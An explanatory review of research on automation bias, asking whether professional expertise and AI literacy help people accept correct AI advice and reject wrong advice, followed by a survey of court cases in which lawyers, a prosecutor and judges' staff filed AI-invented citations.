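In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what follow-up a patient needs. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the system was a simulation. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

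The table shows how often each group chose the right category. The last column gives the accuracy formula's result for the 40 later mammograms, with *p* = 0.7.

| Experience | Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

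Only the very experienced group scored above the 70% that a reader would have achieved by accepting every suggestion, and only slightly. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), these readers had more than 15 years of experience on average, and Dratsch was surprised that wrong suggestions affected them at all.

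The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in a clinic. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher error rate than that of deployed systems, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The readers also had little chance to discover how bad the system was. Ten right suggestions in a row look like a good record but are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. In addition, the percentages compare different mammograms, those with right suggestions and those with wrong ones. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to read, part of the drop would have occurred without any advice.

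*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) avoids this last problem, because each case appeared with right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others. The participants were 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training as specialists. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the 15 fictional cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and the wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones.

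The advanced residents recommended the right next step in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong. For the early-stage residents, the rate fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. In the cancer cases, where a wrong estimate made the risk look too low, their rate fell from 92% to 48%.

These residents read descriptions of images, so the experiment did not test whether they could find a tumour themselves. It also had no condition without AI. The patients were fictional and had no biopsy results, so the two radiologists' consensus served as the right answer. But the difference between the groups is large, and it can't be due to harder cases receiving the wrong estimates.

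### Autism and skin disease

The evidence on autism diagnosis is much weaker. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ADIS, a narrow AI system that underlines sentences in a child's notes that match diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis based on the number of matches. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, each judged four real cases, two with ADIS and two without.

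When ADIS was wrong, the trainees got 0% of their decisions right, while the trained clinicians got 66.7% right. When ADIS was right, the trainees did better, getting 68.8% right compared with the clinicians' 56.3%. Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but leads clinicians to rely too much on their own diagnostic habits.

This conclusion is based on very few decisions. When ADIS was wrong, the trainees made four decisions and the trained clinicians made six. Six of these ten concerned a child called River, whose notes included a sentence the researchers had failed to remove, saying that the child had autism. Of the other four decisions, the two by trainees were wrong and the two by trained clinicians were right. When clinicians judged River without ADIS, the trainees were right three times out of four and the trained clinicians were wrong both times. The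 trainees did better when ADIS was right, with 11 correct decisions out of 16 against the trained clinicians' nine. The study is consistent with expertise protecting against wrong advice, but provides little evidence that it does.

A larger experiment on skin disease, in which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians with several AI aids, gives clearer evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the laypeople became more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI, and that they trusted a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong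 advice more than experienced doctors did, which suggests that the protection comes from practice as well as medical knowledge.

Some groups of doctors have been less resistant to wrong advice. In the experiment behind *Do as AI say* (2021), doctors diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?*, a newsletter summary, reports that 27% of the 138 radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice, compared with 41% of the 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Some of these doctors would have been wrong without the advice, so the figures overstate how many it misled. The radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from AI, but this did not protect them, because wrong advice was about as harmful whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert.

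### What expertise supplies

Expertise lets a professional check AI advice against her own judgement. Without further research, however, she will seldom overrule wrong advice in a case she would have got wrong alone. Her average accuracy can overstate the share of the AI's errors she can catch. A radiologist who is right in 90% of all cases may be right in only 60% of those where the AI errs, if the same images are difficult for both.

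But people who can find the right answer on their own can still give it up when AI advice is wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports how nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless structure as a possible aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in an artery). Without AI, the inexperienced and very experienced readers each rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable. With the AI's false marks, the inexperienced readers' share fell to 23.3%, the moderately experienced readers' share fell from 60% to 46.7%, and the very experienced readers' share did not change.

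Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, but the comparison is informative because it includes readings without AI. Without AI, the inexperienced readers were as likely as the experts to reach the right conclusion, but they were much less likely to keep it when the AI was wrong. This may be because experts can identify the structure the AI marked. One of the false marks was on an infundibulum, a normal widening where a small artery branches off. A reader who recognises it can explain the AI's mistake, while one who sees nothing alarming may assume that the software detected something she missed.

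Expertise also helps professionals recognize implausible answers, even when they are unsure of the right one. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked their residents to rate their confidence in each risk estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents distinguished right estimates from wrong ones much better, with median ratings of 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 among early-stage residents.

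The size of the errors probably made this easier. Half of the wrong estimates were off by at least 41 points, and a specialist who reads a description of an obvious cancer will notice if the software rates the risk as low. An estimate that was off by ten points would look much less strange, but it could still change a decision near the biopsy threshold.

### Where expertise stops

The same sense of what is implausible helps less when the AI's mistake is to miss something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so they missed many cancers that they could find unaided. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors, so the drop in routine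 screening may be smaller. Because the AI made no odd suggestion for the readers to question, their only defence was to search the whole image as thoroughly as they would without it.

Experts may also fail to notice when an AI's advice doesn't match the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician imagined treating 60 patients with a fictional disease. A supposed AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether they recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

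In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 55.7% of the others. On average, each physician left about 13 of the 30 "low-sensitivity" patients untreated, which meant between six and seven fewer recoveries. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest.

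The second experiment, with the other 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians still gave it to 78.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 36.8% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the true value was zero.

The physicians' own choices made the mistake harder to detect. At these rates, a physician in the second experiment would see about 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and about eight in the other. The difference arises because she gave the drug to twice as many patients in the first group, but it looks as if the drug works better there. She could have discovered that the drug was useless by comparing treated with untreated patients, but there were only six or seven untreated patients in the group where she expected it to work.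 She would have had to withhold the drug from more of the patients whom the AI recommended treating, or keep careful count.

Clinical expertise may still help doctors catch a bad classification. Vinas and colleagues invented the disease so that medical knowledge couldn't help, and they gave the physicians no symptoms or histories. In a real clinic, a doctor might notice that the "low-sensitivity" patients had the same condition as everyone else. The online platform also relied on the physicians' own statements that they were doctors. The experiments tested whether medical training gives people a general habit of checking predictions against outcomes, and here that habit was too weak. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability did not predict how much the labels influenced their treatment decisions.

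Expertise also gives less protection against errors in facts that a professional has to look up. An experienced litigator will notice if a chatbot misstates a rule that she applies every week. But if it states the rule correctly and supports it with an invented case, her knowledge makes the citation more believable, because a real court could well have said the same thing. She can't tell from experience whether the case exists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports that users become more likely to defer to an AI system as its output gets harder to verify. If this applies to experts too, they may be most inclined to accept the statements that they can't check from their own knowledge.

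### Experts who reject good advice

Experts can accept too much AI advice, but they can also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. These rejections have made experts' decisions worse in several professions.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues in which professional forecasters valued algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Because they discounted the advice, the forecasters lost part of the advantage that their knowledge should have given them.

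Experienced radiologists have made the same mistake. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes experiments in which 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians diagnosed cases with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. It attributes many of the wrong diagnoses to physicians who monitored their own reasoning poorly while assessing the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite this research as evidence that experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, and that those who dismissed the AI were more often wrong. The comparison is tentative because only 12 participants were experienced. The four Strasbourg radiologists dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers even though they had studied the system's common failures.

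For auditors, it is harder to say whether rejecting the advice did harm. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that a client's management had made a poor estimate. Auditors who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who believed it came from a human specialist. The experiment had no true value to score them against, but the difference is hard to defend because it depended on the source of the evidence. In a real audit, smaller corrections would leave the accounts closer to what management wanted.

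Judges' bail decisions are harder to evaluate. In many American courts, a judge sees an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial, along with a recommendation that the judge may override. If she releases someone against the recommendation, the outcome eventually shows whether she was right. But if she detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns what that person would have done. A judge who detained people unnecessarily would therefore look better on a simple count of bad outcomes among released defendants.

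Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a statistical method to account for these missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. These findings concern predictive accuracy, and a judge may have legal grounds for a decision that are unrelated to risk.

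### Do experts under-rely and novices over-rely?

Wolczynski and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that experts discount even superior advice, while novices follow even poor advice. The claim about novices fits most of the experiments above, but the claim about experts is more doubtful.

Experts mostly did better than novices when the AI was right, which suggests that they don't routinely reject good advice. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers scored 82.3% with right suggestions and inexperienced readers 79.7%. Among the residents who saw right risk estimates, the advanced group scored 90.7% and the early-stage group 77.3%. The autism study is the only one in which experts did worse, by two decisions.

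This test is imperfect, because an expert who ignores right advice will often reach the right answer anyway. Relative AI reliance, which counts only cases where the person was wrong at first, would be a better measure, but the reported accuracy rates can't show it. Experts could therefore be relying too little on AI in the few cases where they need help, and still have high overall accuracy because of their skill in the other cases.

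Experts can also over-rely on AI, as the breast-screening readers did when it missed a cancer. And novices don't always gain from good advice. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 early-stage medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate, but correct explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than students who saw no explanation. This suggests that novices don't accept everything the AI tells them, because if they did, the correct explanations should have helped.

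Skill in a field makes it easier to tell right advice from wrong, at least where the expert can judge the case herself. Confidence makes people less willing to accept any advice, and Wolczynski and colleagues argue that it is the main reason self-described experts rely on advice too little. In their experiment, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always appropriate. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the experiment went on. The decline was smaller when the AI advised on only some of the decisions, apparently because participants found it tiring to keep comparing its recommendations with their own views. The participants weren't necessarily professionals, and nobody told them whether they or the AI had been right.

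Professionals can become more confident with training without becoming much more accurate. In the autism study, fully trained clinicians rated their confidence at an average of 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 2, while trainees averaged 0.92. Yet the trained clinicians were right in 63.6% of their decisions, compared with 60% for trainees. A hospital that chose the more confident group to supervise ADIS would get people who were more willing to overrule the software but hardly better at diagnosing these cases. Before relying on senior staff to catch an AI system's mistakes, a hospital should test them on cases with known answers, first without the AI and then with advice that is sometimes wrong.

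## Do people who know more about AI rely on it more accurately?

The evidence so far doesn't establish that people who know more about AI follow its advice more accurately. People who rate their own AI knowledge highly are more confident in their AI-assisted answers, but no more accurate. People who score well on tests of AI knowledge seem to do better on some tasks. Hardly anyone has checked whether either group is better at telling right advice from wrong.

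### Confidence among people who say they understand AI

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each participant had ChatGPT-4o open beside the problem and had to send it at least one message before answering. At the end, participants estimated how many they had solved.

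On average they solved 13.0 problems and believed they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people had averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, so ChatGPT probably helped. But ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.7 over 100 runs, slightly better than the people using it.

The participants also rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item scale with three parts: technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Those who rated themselves higher on any part were more confident in their answers. Those who claimed more technical understanding also overestimated their scores more, though the effect was small (a correlation of 0.21). By the study's figures, someone at the 84th percentile for technical understanding would overestimate by about 4.3 problems, compared with 3.5 for the average participant. The other two parts had no clear link with overestimation, and none of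 the three predicted how many problems people solved.

In a second study, with 452 participants, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate estimates, in case the first group hadn't tried to estimate accurately. The 245 people who used ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems on average and believed they had solved 17.1. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.20, almost the same as before. The second study also added a control group of 207 people without AI, who solved 9.7 problems on average and believed they had solved 13.6.

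In the first study, people using ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems and the control group, without it, overestimated by 3.9, so the AI can't be the main reason for their overconfidence. People also don't always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI, participants in every group underestimated their scores on a final test, by between 0.5 and 0.9 points out of six.

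In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". "Brings" is too strong for a correlation between two self-reports. Someone who tends to think well of their own abilities will give high answers to both "How well do you understand AI?" and "How many did you get right?", even if neither affects the other. Asking the control group about AI literacy would have helped to test this explanation, but the researchers gave the literacy scale only to participants who used ChatGPT.

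### What self-assessment leaves open about reliance

Estimating a total score is less useful to a professional than knowing which answers are doubtful. A lawyer who doubts the paragraphs of a memo that contain errors can check those paragraphs. Fernandes and colleagues measured this ability by comparing each person's confidence in right and wrong answers. In the first study, average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The second study found nearly the same rate with ChatGPT (62%) and without it (61%).

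People who rated their technical understanding higher did not rely on AI more accurately. In the second study, they relied on it somewhat less accurately, with a correlation of −0.21. The correlation in the first study was weaker and could have been due to chance.

These results suggest how overconfidence could do harm. A person who believes 17 answers out of 20 are right has less reason to look for mistakes than one who believes 13 are. But the experiments didn't test whether the more confident participants checked less. The experiments also can't show who relied on ChatGPT appropriately, because participants didn't record their own answers before consulting it.

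Many participants probably had no independent answer to record. In the first study, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Aalto University reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per question, though the average in the first study was 2.4, so a minority presumably sent many more. Welsch suggests that a longer exchange might give people better cues about how well they are doing. Showing them more of the model's reasoning may not be enough. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten similar problems. Those who saw a summary of the reasoning beside the answer performed no better than those who saw only the answer.

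### AI knowledge and readiness to accept advice

An older experiment did record people's answers before and after advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from a narrow AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each person did this ten times, with no recommendation in some rounds.

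Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to follow it too readily, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. Their index of "AI background" combined two quiz questions about AI, familiarity with AI from the news or friends, and experience with programming and AI applications. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of people switching their answer was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, and then fell to 16% at the top.

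The curve has the predicted shape, but it is shallow, and the decline at high scores is uncertain. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. In the statistical model, switching peaks at a score of about 0.42, so most participants were on the rising part of the curve. The 16% figure seems to describe someone with a score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At that score, the model implies about 19%, almost the same as for participants with the lowest scores.

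These percentages also understate how strongly people followed the advice. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the advice contradicted the participant's first answer about half the time. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, then switching in 20%, 25% and 16% of all rounds means they switched in roughly 40%, 50% and 32% of the rounds with a disagreement.

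Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy. The advice was right only about half the time, and participants chose correctly in 53% of the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Following the advice instead of their own choice would therefore have made little difference to their accuracy on average. The curve shows how readily people accepted advice, but not whether those with more AI background were better at judging it.

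In 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets scored about twice as high on the AI quiz, and 14% of them answered both questions correctly. They changed their answer after 14% of recommendations, compared with 23% for the young civilians. (The paper also gives lower rates for both groups, with a similar ratio between them.)

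Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust in AI. Their most interesting evidence is that cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they were told it was still being tested. The young civilians made almost no distinction. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, and it draws on knowledge of the particular tool. In this experiment, though, it could not improve anyone's accuracy, because the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other.

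The cadets may have switched less simply because they were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. People who can do a task have less reason to take advice on it, whatever they know about AI. The two groups also answered three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel found what looks like the opposite of the rising part of the curve. Across several studies of consumers, people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI. They were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Their receptivity didn't come from thinking AI more capable or more ethical, and the pattern was weaker for tasks that didn't seem to require human qualities.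 But being keen to use AI doesn't mean following its advice when it is wrong, since a person who enjoys having a chatbot write a poem may still check what it says about a tax deadline.

AI literacy may affect how people use AI more than how much they use it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university. Their beliefs about AI's usefulness and ease of use predicted how heavily they relied on it, while their AI literacy predicted which kind of reliance they showed. Hossain expected more literate students to favour "strategic" use, in which the writer keeps control and evaluates the output, over "dependent" use, in which the AI supplies the thinking. The study used self-reports and did not check the accuracy of the students' work. Only 4.5% of the students, about 17 people, fell into the dependent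 group.

### Self-rated and tested literacy

Much of the research on AI literacy measures what people believe they know. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 13 self-report instruments and only three that tested performance. The paper introduces the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, which has 20 multiple-choice questions on understanding AI, applying it, evaluating its output, and ethics. One question asks what a token is. Another describes an AI summary of a research paper and asks what to do next. The options include asking the AI for more details, getting a second AI to summarise the paper, and checking the summary against the original.

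*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) used this test instead of a self-report scale, with a correction for guessing. The standard formula is

corrected score = *R* − *W* / (*C* − 1),

where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of options per question. Someone who guesses at all 20 questions, each with four options, will on average get five right and 15 wrong, for a corrected score of 5 − 15/3 = 0. A self-rating has no such zero point, because there is nothing to compare it with.

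Jin and colleagues checked the quality of the test questions with 355 university students, then had another 83 students work on tasks with a chatbot. Test scores predicted how well these students did better than their ratings of their own proficiency with ChatGPT. This is the best reason to prefer a test to self-ratings. A law firm that lets people use AI unsupervised because they call themselves AI-literate may mainly be choosing people who are confident.

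However, the outcome was task performance, which is not the same as appropriate reliance. A student could do well by writing clearer prompts and still accept every mistake the chatbot made. A good multiple-choice score may also partly reflect general ability, which would help with the task too. Jin and colleagues warn that a lack of subject knowledge can look like a lack of AI literacy, and say researchers need to control for it.

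People who give the right answer on a test may still not act on it at work. Most professionals would probably choose "check the original paper", for example, but that doesn't show they would check it when they are busy.

The right answers also change. One question is whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately in real time. "Yes" was a reasonable answer in 2024, because a model's training data stop at a certain date. Many chatbots can now search the web, so someone who still answers "yes" may know less about current tools than someone who answers "no" and is marked wrong.

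### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears when we look at what each study measured.

| Study | Outcome | What went with more AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Estimate of one's own score | Slightly more overestimation, with no difference in actual score |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Changing an answer after advice | Slightly more switching, then less |
| Kahn and colleagues | Changing an answer after advice | Less switching among cadets |
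| Tully, Longoni and Appel | Receptivity to AI | Less receptivity |
| Hossain | Amount and kind of reliance | A different kind of reliance |
| Jin and colleagues | Performance on tasks with a chatbot | Better performance |

All of these findings could be true of the same person. She might find AI less magical than her colleagues do, use it more skilfully, rarely change her mind on its advice and still think too highly of the result. But we can't learn from any of these findings how accurate she is when the AI is right (*a*) or when it is wrong (*o*).

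Differences in how often people use AI can further distort the comparison. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten. A novice consults it ten times a week and accepts 40% of its errors, while an experienced user consults it a hundred times and accepts only 20%. On average, the novice accepts 0.4 errors a week and the experienced user accepts two. A survey that asked how often AI had misled them would make the experienced user look worse, although she catches a larger share of its errors. An experiment that gives everyone the same number of cases avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure the added harm from using AI more often.

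The participants in these studies were students, cadets and members of the public, and none of the studies tested judges, lawyers or doctors at their own work. AI literacy may help people more when they can act on it. For example, a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent court cases can check a case in a database in a minute, while a layperson who knows the same thing may not know where to look.

### Why these correlations can't predict what training would do

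Horowitz and Kahn's curve compares different people at one moment, so it doesn't show how a person's reliance on AI changes as they learn. It is not evidence that a short course would turn wary novices into over-trusting beginners, though Kahn and colleagues come close to reading it that way when they describe the cadets as starting "further along the curve". People in the middle of the curve had picked up their knowledge from the news, friends or work, and they may have differed from the novices in many other ways, such as curiosity about technology or willingness to change their minds.

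People who know more about AI may have been readier to accept its advice before they learned about it, because people who like AI use it more and learn about it as a result. A course for people without that enthusiasm might teach them the same facts without making them any readier to accept advice.

The more encouraging correlations have the same weakness. The cadets had received military training and some instruction in AI, but they also came from a selective academy, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't establish what caused the difference. The students who scored well on Jin and colleagues' test might have done well with a chatbot even if they had never learned how one works.

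A course can also teach things that these measures of literacy hardly cover, such as which questions a firm's own research tool tends to get wrong. To find out whether teaching helps, researchers have to choose at random who is taught, as some have begun to do with judges and doctors, and then count how often each group follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice.

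## Why do professionals who have been warned still submit invented citations?

Judges often explain what went wrong when a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, so court decisions are a useful record of how professionals rely on AI in real work. Several of the lawyers in these decisions knew that chatbots invent sources. They could have found the error by looking up the source, which takes no knowledge of AI, so most of the incidents are failures of diligence. But a better understanding of AI might have helped some of the people involved, who trusted a check that could not work or may not have realised that AI had supplied the source.

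### From one case to more than two thousand

The problem became widely known in June 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's online database of court decisions, records that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, told the court he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases.

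After that case, few lawyers could credibly say the same. Willison (2025) writes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, that in 2023 he expected the publicity to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. He calls that expectation naive.

Two years after *Mata*, England's High Court dealt with two such incidents together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, like the official database of judgments, even if someone else did it or it came from an internet search.

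Charlotin started the database in April 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that it held 149 cases that June and 690 in mid-December. By June 2026 it held about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The newest figure, 2,334, comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a profile of Charlotin published on 23 November.

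The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools.

Reporting delays probably explain part of this fall. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin must have added about 250 older decisions since then, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way. Canadian figures show no decline so far. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that another database, Courtready, recorded 104 Canadian decisions about misuse of AI in 2025 and 146 between January and 24 September 2026.

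### Why the count is not an error rate

We can't calculate from the database how often lawyers' AI-assisted documents contain invented citations, because it doesn't record how many such documents they file. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026. It also cites an analysis by LawDistrict, a legal documents company, in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. If that share held for those six months, about 230 cases involved lawyers. That would be one case for every 4,300 AI-assisted documents if lawyers had filed a million of them, but one for every 87 if they had filed 20,000.

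The share of professionals is even smaller elsewhere. In Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% of the British entries involve people without lawyers and 18% involve lawyers or law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear, and the tracker includes suspected and disputed cases. In Canada, people without lawyers account for 83% of the decisions examined. These shares don't show that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many documents each group wrote with AI.

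Charlotin's database also includes only errors that an opponent or judge noticed and that the court discussed in a decision Charlotin could find. This probably distorts the mix of errors as well as their number. Of 3,609 errors that LawDistrict examined, 53% were non-existent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. A search can expose a non-existent case in a few seconds, but someone has to read the judgment to find a misdescription. The database may therefore underrepresent the subtler mistakes.

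The growing count also doesn't show that warnings fail, because a lawyer who hears a warning, checks a brief and deletes an invented case never appears in the database. If warnings led 95% of lawyers to check everything, all the cases would come from the other 5%, and each of them would look like proof that warnings don't work. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Individual cases are more useful for finding out why a particular person didn't check.

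### What the people involved knew

A Louisiana lawyer knew that Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, had invented quotations in a draft brief, but he filed its next version without reviewing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the court's May 2026 order in the case, a personal injury suit called *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*. A law clerk had found the invented quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer had pointed out the errors to Claude and asked it to correct them. The judge found seven quotations in the filed version that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

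This lawyer knew that AI was involved and that it invented quotations, and he still did not check. The Straits Times reports that he had believed the new version was accurate, which suggests he did not understand that a chatbot without access to the judgment can only generate another quotation, whereas a junior colleague asked to correct a misquotation can go back and read the judgment.

Renfer, a US government lawyer, had less of an excuse. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that he had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and had not been candid about it. The quotations got into the brief because he drafted it with a generative AI tool and did not verify the contents. The court limited the penalty to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professional consequences. More knowledge of AI would hardly have helped, since he was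 prepared to submit the brief anyway.

An English prosecutor, by contrast, may not have known that AI was involved. In April 2026, a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) recorded her decision to continue prosecuting a child. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the record cited a nonexistent 2024 judgment, *R v J*, three times. The prosecutor later said that she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision, but the child's lawyers argued that that decision did not contain the principles she had stated. The High Court called her explanation unsatisfactory but held that the error did not affect the outcome.

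Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the Guardian understands the false case came from an AI summary in an internet search. The judgment does not mention AI, and the CPS said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may have mistaken the summary for an ordinary search result, or recognised it as AI output and trusted it. The CPS already had a strict AI policy that required human checks for accuracy, but such a policy offers little protection if people don't realise they are using AI.

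The child's barrister accepted that several of the principles in the record were uncontroversial, so the prosecutor's legal knowledge may have made the invented case more believable.

Two American federal judges issued faulty decisions in 2025 after their staff used AI. Both explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, although his chambers prohibited it. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual review was complete, and both withdrew the decisions.

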